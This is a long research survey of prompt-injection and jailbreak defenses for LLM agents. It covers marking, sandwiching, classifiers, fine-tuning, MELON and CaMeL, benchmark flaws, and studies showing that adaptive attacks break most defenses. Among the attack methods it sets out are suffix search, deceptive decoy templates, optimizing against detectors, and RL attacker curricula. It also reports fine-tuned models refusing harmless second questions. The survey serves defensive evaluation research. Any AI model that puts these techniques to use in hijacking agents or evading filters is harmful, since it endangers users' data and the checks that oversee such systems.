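*Marking* puts special characters around everything a tool returns and tells the model to ignore instructions between them. *Repeating*, also called sandwiching, states the user's request again after each tool result, so that the attacker's text no longer comes last. Both add little overhead and can even help the agent complete ordinary tasks, presumably because they emphasize the user's request. Marking did little to stop the attacks. Repeating cut the ASR by about half, but Debenedetti and colleagues doubted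 that it would work against an adaptive attack, because the attacker could tell the model to ignore any instructions that follow.

A *classifier* is a separate model that reads each tool result and flags any that seem to contain an injection. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the security company ProtectAI's classifier wrongly flagged 28% of clean tool results, and the agent completed fewer than a third of the users' tasks under attack. Testing the classifier on InjecAgent would not have revealed this drawback.

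DataSentinel detects injections by asking a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the answer, the model probably followed an instruction in that text instead. DataSentinel trains the detector to be easy to hijack, which should make it more sensitive. On AgentDojo, it almost never flagged clean data but missed 49% of the injections.

PromptArmor needs no training. It uses a general-purpose language model to check a tool result for injections and quote any it finds. A program then deletes the quoted words, and the agent continues with the rest. The agent remained useful because the program usually deleted only the attack. The method depends on the model's ability to recognize prompt injection. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of injections, but only 16% after Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions.

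*Fine-tuning* changes the agent's own model. StruQ separates the user's instruction from the data with reserved markers, then trains the model to carry out only the user's instruction, using examples in which some of the data contains an injected task. SecAlign uses pairs of answers to an attacked prompt to train the model to prefer the answer that serves the user over the one that serves the attacker. Shi and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison because the fine-tuned models did poorly on AgentDojo's tasks even without an attack.

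MELON compares two runs of the agent, the second with the user's request hidden but the data kept. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the data probably caused it. MELON doesn't look for particular words, so rewording an attack shouldn't be enough to defeat it, but the agent has to do its work twice.

Debenedetti and colleagues' tool filter has the agent choose the tools it expects to need, and give up the rest, before it reads any untrusted data. An agent that has only the tool for reading email can't send any. This protection doesn't depend on the attack's wording, but in 17% of AgentDojo's security cases the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attacker's. CaMeL, a more elaborate design that also restricts what the agent can do, had an ASR of 0% in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison but completed only 54% of ordinary tasks.

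The two papers' results are not fully comparable, even though both used AgentDojo. With the tool filter, the agent's utility under attack was 19% in one paper and 56% in the other. The papers used different models and attacks, and Shi and colleagues ran 629 security cases, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran 949 from a larger version of AgentDojo. The results mostly agree on which defenses reduce the ASR a lot and which reduce it little, but small differences in scores between papers are not meaningful.

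### A simple filter that nearly solved the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a defense they describe as simple. Their Sanitizer is a language model that receives the user's request and each tool result, and rewrites the result to leave out anything that looks like an injected instruction. They gave it the same instructions on every benchmark. They also tried a second filter, the Minimizer, which removes unnecessary private information from whatever the agent sends to a tool. On AgentDojo, the Minimizer alone reduced the ASR to 18%, but it deleted details the agent needed.

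The table shows the Sanitizer's results with GPT-4o, in percent. Tau-bench tests agents in long customer-service conversations and includes no attacks, so Bhagwatkar and colleagues added attempts to steal data.

| Benchmark | ASR, no defense | ASR, Sanitizer | Utility under attack, no defense | Utility under attack, Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.69 | 0.00 | 50.01 | 69.15 |
| InjecAgent | 8.30 | 0.30 | not measured | not measured |
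| InjecAgent, with the emphatic sentence | 3.80 | 0.00 | not measured | not measured |
| Tau-bench, with added attacks | 56.09 | 0.00 | 47.40 | 63.91 |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.75 | 16.33 | 68.75 | 63.42 |

The paper's abstract claims perfect security on all four benchmarks, but the last row contradicts this. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remaining 16.33% to several attack tools in Agent Security Bench that do harmless things. The Sanitizer leaves requests to use these tools alone, but the benchmark counts any use of them as a successful attack.

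With the defense, benign utility on AgentDojo fell from 83% to 74%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues looked at the nine tasks where utility fell in at least two of three runs. In seven of them, the Sanitizer had kept the necessary information but the agent still made a mistake. In the other two, the Sanitizer had deleted something important.

InjecAgent's results also show how quickly a fixed attack becomes outdated. In 2024, the emphatic sentence nearly doubled the attack success rate on GPT-4. With GPT-4o, it cut the rate by more than half, probably because it made the attack more obvious.

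### Errors in the benchmarks

While testing the Sanitizer, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found problems in the benchmarks. Some of AgentDojo's injections replaced information that the user's task required, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent could not have completed the task even if it ignored the attacker. Some checks were also too strict. One task asks the agent to send someone a summary, and the check failed if that person received more than one new message, even if one was the right summary. After the team corrected these problems, GPT-4o's utility under attack without any defense rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. Earlier papers had therefore attributed some failures to attacks when the benchmark had caused them.

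Agent Security Bench had a more serious problem. Its agents split each request into two steps and chose tools for each, but the benchmark then added the attacker's tools to the selection whether or not the agent had chosen them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agents choose from the full set, which still included the attacker's tools, the attack success rate without any defense fell from about 70% to 9.25%.

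Zhang and colleagues had stated that their attacker could add tools to the agent's toolkit, and such an attacker is conceivable. But the original procedure also put the attacker's tool on the short list for each task. A prompt injection score should measure whether the planted text gets the agent to pick the tool, and the short list had already narrowed the agent's choice considerably in the attacker's favor. The utility score was also flawed, because tools returned the same prepared answers whatever the agent's request, so an agent could get full marks by calling every available tool.

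Comparing defenses on the original benchmark would have mostly measured this quirk. Marking the data, for instance, left the attack success rate at 71%, and repeating the request left it at 69%. Neither defense could do anything about tools that the benchmark itself gave the agent.

### A new attack separates two defenses

To test whether the low scores would hold up against a stronger attack, Bhagwatkar and colleagues built one with three stages, each tried only on the cases where earlier stages failed. The first stage uses one of AgentDojo's own templates. The second uses seven new templates that disguise the attacker's instruction as trustworthy background information, sometimes next to an obviously malicious decoy. In the third, a language model given information about how the defense works rewrites the attack up to ten times, using feedback from earlier attempts.

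They ran it in AgentDojo's Slack environment against PromptArmor and their own Sanitizer. The table shows the percentage of cases that each stage added.

| Stage | PromptArmor | Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's template | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| New deceptive templates | 64.0 | 12.5 |
| Adaptive rewriting | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| Total ASR | 75.5 | 30.0 |

On the original templates, both defenses had an ASR near zero, so their AgentDojo scores gave no reason to expect such different results. Most of PromptArmor's failures came from the new templates, which did not adapt during the test, so different wording was enough to cause them. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the Sanitizer did better because it writes a new version of the tool result, while PromptArmor has to find and quote the attack before deleting it. A decoy could plausibly exploit this by giving PromptArmor something else to find.

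Shi and colleagues had tested PromptArmor against an adaptive attack and reported an ASR of 0.34%. They used AgentVigil, a program that keeps changing attack templates and selects those that succeed most often. But the search produced a rather weak attack. The templates it found while attacking PromptArmor succeeded in only 37% of cases against an agent with no defense, while templates it had developed against the undefended agent succeeded in 70%. Like the developers of several image defenses, Shi and colleagues had tested adaptively but not well enough to find the weakness.

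Neither three-stage total should be taken as an estimate for all four environments, because Slack is an easy one to attack. Attackers control much of what the agent reads there, and the first version of AgentDojo reported an ASR of 92% there for GPT-4o. The Sanitizer's developers also designed the attack, and outsiders might have broken the Sanitizer more often. Their result is strong evidence that PromptArmor's near-zero score was misleading, but weaker evidence of how safe the Sanitizer is.

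Bhagwatkar and colleagues credit AgentDojo with an "instrumental role" in getting research on indirect injection started, and recommend using their corrected version of it, with the Sanitizer as a standard baseline. They advise researchers to stop using InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench to evaluate security. Future benchmarks, they say, should measure utility with and without attacks, not interfere with the agent's choices, and include adaptive attacks.

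### What fine-tuned defenses learned

A new attack can show that a defense fails without revealing what the defense had learned to detect. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) investigated what defenses learn by using prompts that contain no attack. They compared ordinary versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, two families of open models, with versions fine-tuned using StruQ and SecAlign.

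One experiment put two unrelated, harmless questions into a single prompt and recorded whether the model refused to answer each one. The questions came from existing tests, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions that each model refused.

| Model | Refused first question | Refused second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
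| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

Llama 3's accuracy on the second question in a prompt fell from 62% to 5% after StruQ training. When Li and colleagues put five questions in a prompt, Mistral with StruQ was less likely to answer each successive one. The effect was smaller on harder science questions, where Llama 3 with StruQ refused 66% of second questions and the ordinary model refused 8%.

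This is more direct evidence of what a defense learned than a high ASR, which may only mean that the attacker was more skillful than earlier ones. Here there was no attacker, and both questions were harmless. The fine-tuned models answered most of the first questions but refused many of the second, so they were reacting to a question's position. The intrusion detectors that Mahoney and Chan examined had similarly relied on unfamiliar addresses.

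The shortcut fits the attacks, since all five templates from Liu and colleagues add the attacker's task after the user's data, so an extra task near the end of a prompt is often an injection. Li and colleagues attribute the bias to training data dominated by a few obvious kinds of attack, with too few harmless examples that resemble them. They did not test whether retraining on more varied data would remove the bias, and they did not trace it to any particular benchmark. StruQ's refusals may also be correct. StruQ trains models to ignore tasks in the part of the prompt reserved for data, so refusing the second question is a mistake only if it came in the part reserved for the user.

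Li and colleagues also tested whether particular words trigger refusals, using 113 harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 53.9% of them, compared with 13.8% of ordinary harmless prompts, and Lakera's flagged 58.5%, compared with 9.1%. The two sets contain different prompts, so the words may not explain the whole gap. When the words were removed, ProtectAI's rate fell to 23.8%, but Lakera's fell only to 47.7%, so many of Lakera's false positives must have had another cause.

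The paper reports that a single trigger word raised refusals by 40 to 50 percentage points in both fine-tuned models and classifiers, but its results show increases that large only for these two classifiers. Llama 3 with SecAlign refused 15.9% of the prompts with trigger words, compared with 7.1% for the ordinary model, and Mistral with SecAlign refused none.

Li and colleagues also argue that the fine-tuned models do badly on unfamiliar topics, but they did not vary the topic separately. Most of the accuracy figures they give as evidence match the averages from the experiment with two questions per prompt, so the models' reaction to position could explain much of the drop.

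## 2024 to 2026: published language-model defenses tested again by attackers who adapt

Developers of many language-model defenses reported low success rates for fixed attacks. From 2024, several groups attacked these defenses with methods chosen for each one, much as others had done with image classifiers, and success rates usually rose sharply.

### Early warnings

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, combined a handwritten template with random search. The template sets rules for the model's answer. A program then adds a 25-token suffix, randomly changes a few tokens at a time, and keeps any change that makes the model more likely to begin its answer with an agreeing word. The search can take 10,000 steps, but it needs only the model's next-token probabilities, not gradients. Those probabilities were not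 available for most Claude models, but users could write the start of the answer, so the team used that to attack them instead. They adapted the attack to each model, though not to each request. On 50 AdvBench requests graded by GPT-4, the attack success rate was 100% for nearly every model tested.

Their most informative result concerns R2D2, the model that HarmBench's developers had trained against GCG. The usual template succeeded 8% of the time on R2D2, and 12% with random search. R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts made of a request and a suffix, so Andriushchenko and colleagues switched to a prompt that gives the model an unsafe answer to imitate. This succeeded 90% of the time alone and 100% with random search. The same prompt worked less well on other models, such as Llama 2, which suggests that it exploited R2D2's narrow training rather than being a stronger attack in general. This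 is some of the clearest evidence of narrowing in a language-model defense.

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced human testers chat with four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, seeing only the replies. Up to three testers tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, with 30 minutes per attempt. On three of the defenses, the testers succeeded 20 to 65 percentage points more often than six automated attacks combined. On the fourth, a closed model called Cygnet, they succeeded 70.4% of the time, while its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks.

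Li and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly. The automated attacks were limited to one turn of conversation, while human attackers had no limit, and about 92% of the human attackers' successes took more than one turn. The gap may therefore reflect longer conversations as much as human ingenuity. Cygnet's 0% also came from a different test setup. Still, Cygnet did better than a related circuit-breaker model against automated attacks but worse against people, so the automated scores did not reliably show even which defense was stronger. The team released 537 of the successful conversations, giving other researchers another static suite.

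For prompt injection, the first broad test came from Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They attacked eight defenses on 100 of InjecAgent's cases, using GCG and related methods with full access to the agent and the defense. When the defense included a detector, they searched for text that minimized a weighted sum:

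α · (attack loss) + (1 − α) · (detector loss)

The attack loss is low when the agent is likely to call the attacker's tool, and the detector loss is low when the detector is likely to pass the text as harmless. Carlini and Wagner had combined the two goals in the same way against image detectors. ProtectAI's classifier caught 61 of the original attacks. It caught only 1 of the optimized attacks against an agent built on Vicuna, and 10 of those against an agent built on Llama 3.

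Every defense ended with an ASR above 50%. The undefended Llama 3 agent had an ASR of 9%, but that was against the original attacks. It would presumably do worse against optimized text too, so we can't judge from these figures how much protection the defenses gave. Zhan and colleagues also used two small models and did not measure benign utility.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

The largest re-test appeared in October 2025. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, were fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, including Florian Tramèr. They attacked twelve defenses of four types:

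- Three add text to the prompt: marking the data, repeating the user's request, and RPO, which optimizes a passage of text to block known jailbreaks.
- Three retrain the model: circuit breakers, StruQ, and MetaSecAlign, a successor to SecAlign.
- Four are filters: ProtectAI's classifier, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- DataSentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know, such as a secret key or a hidden second run.

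Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker, none of them fundamentally new. For each defense, they chose the kind that seemed most likely to work and gave it plenty of resources.

| Attacker | How it works | Budget | Used against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | GCG swaps tokens in a short string | 500 steps with 512 candidates each in standard GCG | RPO |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model proposes text, sees the result and a score, and is trained on its successes | 32 sessions of five attempts per case, repeated during training | RPO, circuit breakers, StruQ, DataSentinel |
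| Search | A language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, guided by another model's scores | Up to 800 queries per case | The eight defenses tested on AgentDojo |
| People | Contestants write attacks and watch the agent respond | More than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes | The same eight |

Attacks using reinforcement learning had a success rate of 98% against RPO and 100% against both circuit breakers and StruQ. Against DataSentinel, they got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

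The team tested the other eight defenses on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The next table gives the results in percent. "Fixed" is the ASR of AgentDojo's "important message" template, and "adaptive" is the ASR of the search attack. MetaSecAlign is itself a defended model, so its first row shows its results alone, and the rows below show its results with another defense added.

| Defense added | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | Gemini 2.5 Pro, benign utility | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | MetaSecAlign, fixed | MetaSecAlign, adaptive |
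|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 74 | 75 | 5 | 96 |
| Marking the data | 28 | 99 | 75 | 47 | 1 | 99 |
| Repeating the request | 21 | 95 | 73 | 69 | 4 | 99 |
| ProtectAI | 15 | 90 | 39 | 81 | 6 | 94 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 72 | 75 | 4 | 95 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 39 | 49 | 0 | 64 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 59 | 56 | 4 | 82 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 58 | 71 | 0 | 84 |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo, and the search attack raised it to 96%. Nasr and colleagues also say that the ASR against marking and repeating rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. That is true for some models, but the 1% comes from adding marking to MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the template. On Gemini, the template still had an ASR of 28% against marking, which was enough to show that the defense didn't work there. GPT-5 Mini held up better than the other models. The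 template never succeeded against it, with or without a defense, and the search attack succeeded 47% to 81% of the time.

The search reached an ASR of 76% against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, when the attacker had not been told about the hidden second run. Once the attacker knew how MELON worked, it found text that asked for the malicious action only during the user's real task, and the ASR rose to 95%.

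The contestants tried to plant instructions in AgentDojo's simulated data, without being told whether a defense was present. On the 29 cases that both they and the search program attempted, the contestants together succeeded in all 29 and the program in 69%. But a case counted as a success for the contestants if any one of them succeeded, and up to several hundred tried each case, while the program had a single run. Only three contestants attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

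### Was evaluation worse than a decade earlier?

Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of language-model defenses had become "strictly worse" than tests of image defenses were ten years before. Researchers testing image classifiers had automatic attacks such as PGD that needed little compute and broke most defenses, so a developer could run a serious test in an afternoon. For language models, automated attacks are slow, need a lot of compute, and are often less effective than a skilled person. Researchers therefore used fixed lists of prompts that had worked against some earlier model, or ran a standard attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defense.

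The comparison is fair in one important respect. CleverHans produced new adversarial images for every classifier, even if its method never changed, whereas a list of stored prompts stays the same for every defense. But "strictly worse" is an overstatement, because almost none of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 had faced an adaptive attack from their developers, while the developers of PromptArmor, DataSentinel and several other recent defenses at least tried one. Nasr and colleagues list papers that relied on fixed prompts but don't measure how common the practice was in either period.

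### Narrow, or only weak?

If the attack success rate against a defense rises from 2% to 96%, the defense may stop only the known attacks, or it may never have offered much protection against anything. The results for undefended models help distinguish these explanations.

On Gemini, marking lowered the success rate of the fixed attack by two percentage points and that of the adaptive attack by one. PromptGuard and Model Armor also did little against the template, so the benchmark showed that these defenses were weak.

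MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned against template attacks. The fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 35% to 5% on the template attack, but only from 100% to 96% under adaptive search. This fits the pattern of a defense narrowed to the known attack. The adaptive attacker did need more queries, with the median number before a success rising from 14 to 37. MELON shows a similar pattern on Gemini, where it lowered the ASR from 30% to 0% under the fixed attack but only from 100% to 89% under the adaptive one.

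In Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo tests on Gemini, the fixed template ranked the defenses in roughly the same order as the adaptive attacks did, with Model Armor the main exception. PIGuard and MELON, the two with a fixed ASR of 0%, also had the two lowest adaptive ASRs. This conflicts with the paper's statement that defenses with near-zero scores on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. With only 80 cases, differences of a few points between defenses could easily be chance. The template seems to have captured some real differences in relative strength, but it was useless for estimating how often an attacker would succeed. On GPT-5 Mini, every fixed score was zero, so the template could not rank the defenses.

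MetaSecAlign and R2D2 became narrow because of the attacks in their training data. None of this shows that AgentDojo made them narrow. The benchmarks probably made the result look acceptable, because a developer who sees 2% on the standard test has little reason to look for more varied attacks to train on.

### How much effort should a test assume?

One objection to these results is that real attackers have limited resources. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives every attack in a category the same number of queries, because attackers pay for access and risk detection if they keep sending suspicious prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* also gave its search attack advantages that real attackers may lack. The attack had access to the filters' confidence scores, and it tuned its text to one user request at a time, although someone sending a malicious email may not know what the recipient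 will ask the assistant to do.

Nasr and colleagues answer that they wanted to know whether each defense works, not how much computation it takes to break. Security researchers conventionally assume a capable attacker who knows the design. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as in cryptography, but a day on a GPU cluster is far less than that. A better answer, from their data, is that successful searches on AgentDojo typically needed few queries. The medians ranged from 13 to 110 across all combinations of model and defense, and few companies would notice an attack that took only 13 queries.

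Some researchers have tried to measure the attacker's effort directly. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that a shared data set and grader don't make a comparison fair if each attack keeps its own search budget. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per request by the ASR to get the cost of one success, then compares that with the cost on the undefended model:

cost per success = average effort / ASR

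If attacks on an undefended model always work and take 20 queries on average, a defense that raises the average to 60 and lowers the ASR to 50% increases the average number of queries per success from 20 to 120. Even with an ASR as high as 50%, that defense might deter an attacker who has to start again with every victim, but it won't deter one who can reuse the same text. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on a large share of requests in a given field.

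Human attackers make results harder to compare and repeat. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that contestants vary in skill and choose where to spend their effort. Outsiders also can't exactly rerun the team's reinforcement-learning attacker, because it was built on a closed model without safety training. This matters more when a search fails, because others need to repeat the search to know how much the failure means. If a search succeeds, anyone with the same model and defense can check whether the resulting text works, however it was found.

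*AgentSecBench* (2026) argues for fixed attacks because a comparison between two defenses means little if one of them faced a stronger attack. Nasr and colleagues don't really dispute this, saying that their figures aren't necessarily comparable across defenses and that they didn't intend to rank the defenses. A fixed attack can support the claim that one defense stops more of that attack than another does, but claiming that a defense will hold requires testing it with an adaptive attack.

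They also agree that filters have some practical value, since many attackers are unsophisticated and just paste in a known prompt. However, filters can make an agent much less useful. PIGuard stopped the template completely on Gemini but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

### Re-tests in 2026

Several groups repeated the exercise in 2026, some with code that others can run. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model to write injections against an 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign. On 13 sets of question-answering and similar tasks, fixed templates had an average ASR of 4% to 7%. The trained attacker, which was trained on only 100 examples from one of the sets, succeeded in 87% of single attempts and at least once in ten attempts on almost every case.

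An ordinary version of the same training method reached a success rate of only 5%. It found so few successes early on that it ended up repeating one kind of prompt. Yin and colleagues fixed this by rewarding variety while successes were rare and giving each success more weight. A developer who had stopped at the ordinary version could have honestly reported that the defense withstood an adaptive attack based on reinforcement learning.

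He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller decline in protection. They tested seven defenses against six adaptive attacks and recorded the success rate of the most effective attack on each defense. On one small open model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. These increases may be overstated, because the adaptive attacks ran on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, while the fixed attacks ran on 420.

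He and colleagues blame defenses that check whether a text looks like an injection instead of whether the agent's next action serves the user's request. They also blame training examples built from a handful of templates. Their own defense trains the agent to check each action against the request, using attacks from a program that gets extra reward for strategies it hasn't used before. The defense kept the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10%. The result is promising, but the same team designed the defense and ran the attacks, and defenses tested that way have a poor record.

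In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, the independent developer Munirathinam (2026) ran a small adaptive test on one of their own detectors, which went from catching 19 of 20 attacks to none.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested defenses against a different threat, in which a user tries to extract secrets from the developer's instructions. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing. Their attacker sent ten prompts per round and improved them between rounds. Five defenses, including repeated security rules and an input filter, leaked the secrets after 39 to 277 rounds. A simple program that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

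That last result is weaker than it looks because the output filter blocks only exact matches, and the scoring also counted only exact matches. If the model had spelled out a password with hyphens between the letters, the filter would have let it through and the score would have recorded no leak. The paper's conclusion that every defense relying on the model eventually broke is also too broad. When the team combined all the defenses except the output filter, 5,000 attacks produced 23 minor leaks and no secrets.

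By September, the attack from *PISmith* had itself gone out of date. Some of the same researchers, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, found that it never succeeded against two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, on the AgentDyn suite. The attacker learns by comparing successes with failures in a batch of K attempts on the same case. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that a batch contains both is:

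1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

With eight attempts per batch, the chance of at least one success is 57% if s is one in ten but only 0.8% if s is one in a thousand. Against a strong enough model, the attacker never succeeds often enough to start learning. The team therefore trained it on a weaker model first, then on Luna, then on Terra. Within ten attempts per case, it succeeded on 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. When the team skipped Luna, the figure for Terra was 1.6%. So a success rate of zero under an adaptive attack can also result from how the attacker was trained, and an attack that is strong now may tell us little several months later.

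The newest models seem harder to attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model it tested, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget. Another experiment reused the 80 cases from Nasr and colleagues, and an adaptive attack with 25 queries broke Gemini 3.6 Flash and its surrounding defenses in 6 of them. A year earlier, the search attack had broken undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in about half of those cases within 13 queries. The attackers differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

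### CaMeL: limiting what an injection can do

All the defenses above depend on a model recognizing an attack, or at least not following it. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Carlini, Tramèr and others introduced in 2025, assumes that some injections will fool the model and limits their effects.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a defense that uses two models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the latest sales report to the client named in a meeting note. A planning model receives only this request, not the note, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python to open the note, extract the client's address, fetch the report, and send it. A second, quarantined model reads the note and returns the address, but it can't use tools. The interpreter that runs the program tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against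 a security policy.

An instruction hidden in the note can't add a bank transfer to the plan, because the plan existed before any model read the note. The instruction can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, but the tag shows that the address came from an untrusted note, so a policy can stop the report from going there. Rewording the attack doesn't help, because this check doesn't depend on the wording.

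*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states the guarantee mathematically. Changing data that the system labels untrusted can't affect any value that passes a test for being trusted. A policy that requires a trusted subject line and body for every email therefore prevents outside text from influencing either. Outside text could still influence the choice of recipient unless the policy covers that too, so the protection depends on the policies people write.

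The design reduces benign utility. In the sales report example, the genuine address comes from the same untrusted note as the fake one, so a strict policy would block the ordinary request along with the attack. A request such as "do whatever this email asks" is even harder to handle, because the planner can't write the steps without reading the email. CaMeL completed only 54% of ordinary tasks in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison, and Nasr and colleagues also say that designs of this kind noticeably reduce utility. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), however, says that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance.

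The guarantee also has gaps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches runs. If the plan is to pay an invoice once a message confirms delivery, a false message can trigger the payment. An attacker can also corrupt an answer without any forbidden tool call, for instance by making the quarantined model return a misleading summary. Because the planner fully trusts the user's request, CaMeL doesn't protect against an attacker's text that the user pastes into the request, or against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python itself is a weak point, because features such as error handling make information flow hard to track.

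Nasr and colleagues did not re-test CaMeL because, in most of the chosen cases, the plan doesn't depend on anything the agent reads, so their attacks were certain to fail. They suggest testing such designs on tasks where the plan depends on what the agent reads.

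## 2023 to 2026: benchmarks that renew their attacks, and the bodies that adopt them

A fixed list of attacks goes out of date as models improve, and experts can't attack every new defense by hand. Benchmark organizers have therefore looked for a steady supply of new attacks. They can pay the public to invent them, keep them secret so they stay useful longer, publish new versions of a suite, or have a program write attacks for each defense. All four methods make it harder to do well on a benchmark just by studying it, but they also make its scores harder to compare or check.

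### Contests for new attacks

HackAPrompt, in 2023, and Microsoft's LLMail-Inject, which began in 2024, invited the public to attack language models and then published the attacks. Anyone can rerun the published attacks, but they form a static suite that developers can train on.

Gray Swan, a security company whose researchers include three of GCG's creators, withheld most of the attacks from its contest on indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) helped design the scenarios. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and then gave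 the user an answer that didn't reveal it. Participants could see the conversation up to the point where their text would appear and knew exactly which action to aim for, two things real attackers often don't know.

The ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counts every attempt, including rough drafts, so it isn't comparable with AgentDojo's. The organizers hid the models' names, and most models attracted 130 to 160 participants, so the ranking is probably meaningful. But the next contest will have different participants, scenarios and models, so a lower ASR could mean that the models are safer or that the contestants are less skilled.

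A contest's attacks are also less varied than their number suggests. Gray Swan removed only exact duplicates, and Dziemian and colleagues then found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one participant. Together, these worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, warns that a large collection may contain many unnoticed repeats of one attack, and reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack.

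### Private attack sets

Gray Swan turned the contest into a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks. It published the software and the scenarios, but only 95 of the attacks. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received everything. Other researchers can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark but can't run it themselves. The company hopes to update the benchmark every quarter through new contests.

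All 95 public attacks worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, and failed on every closed model. Publishing only these attacks avoids releasing ones that work on commercial products, but it makes the public sample a poor test of a strong defense. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks on weak models rarely work on strong ones. None of the benchmark's Qwen attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. A developer whose defense stops all 95 public attacks therefore knows little about how it would do against the private ones.

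New attacks also make it hard to compare older models with newer ones. Contestants tailor their attacks to the contest's models, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than other models. For this reason, Anthropic removed the contest's targets from the comparison in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safety. This allowed it to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The decision is reasonable, but readers can no longer compare some older models' scores across system cards.

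### AgentDojo in official use

AgentDojo became a standard partly because institutions adopted it. *AgentDojo wins the Center for AI Safety SafeBench competition* (2025) reports that the center gave it the $50,000 first prize in a competition for safety benchmarks. By the time it won, the US AI Safety Institute, the part of the government standards agency NIST now called CAISI, was already using it.

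CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025, describes several days of work on AgentDojo. CAISI staff fixed bugs and added more dangerous attacker goals, such as running an unknown program on the user's computer, sending all the user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. They published this version separately, and the US government's data catalog lists it as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*.

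CAISI then tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI wrote new attacks using some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace environment and tried them on the remaining tasks, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

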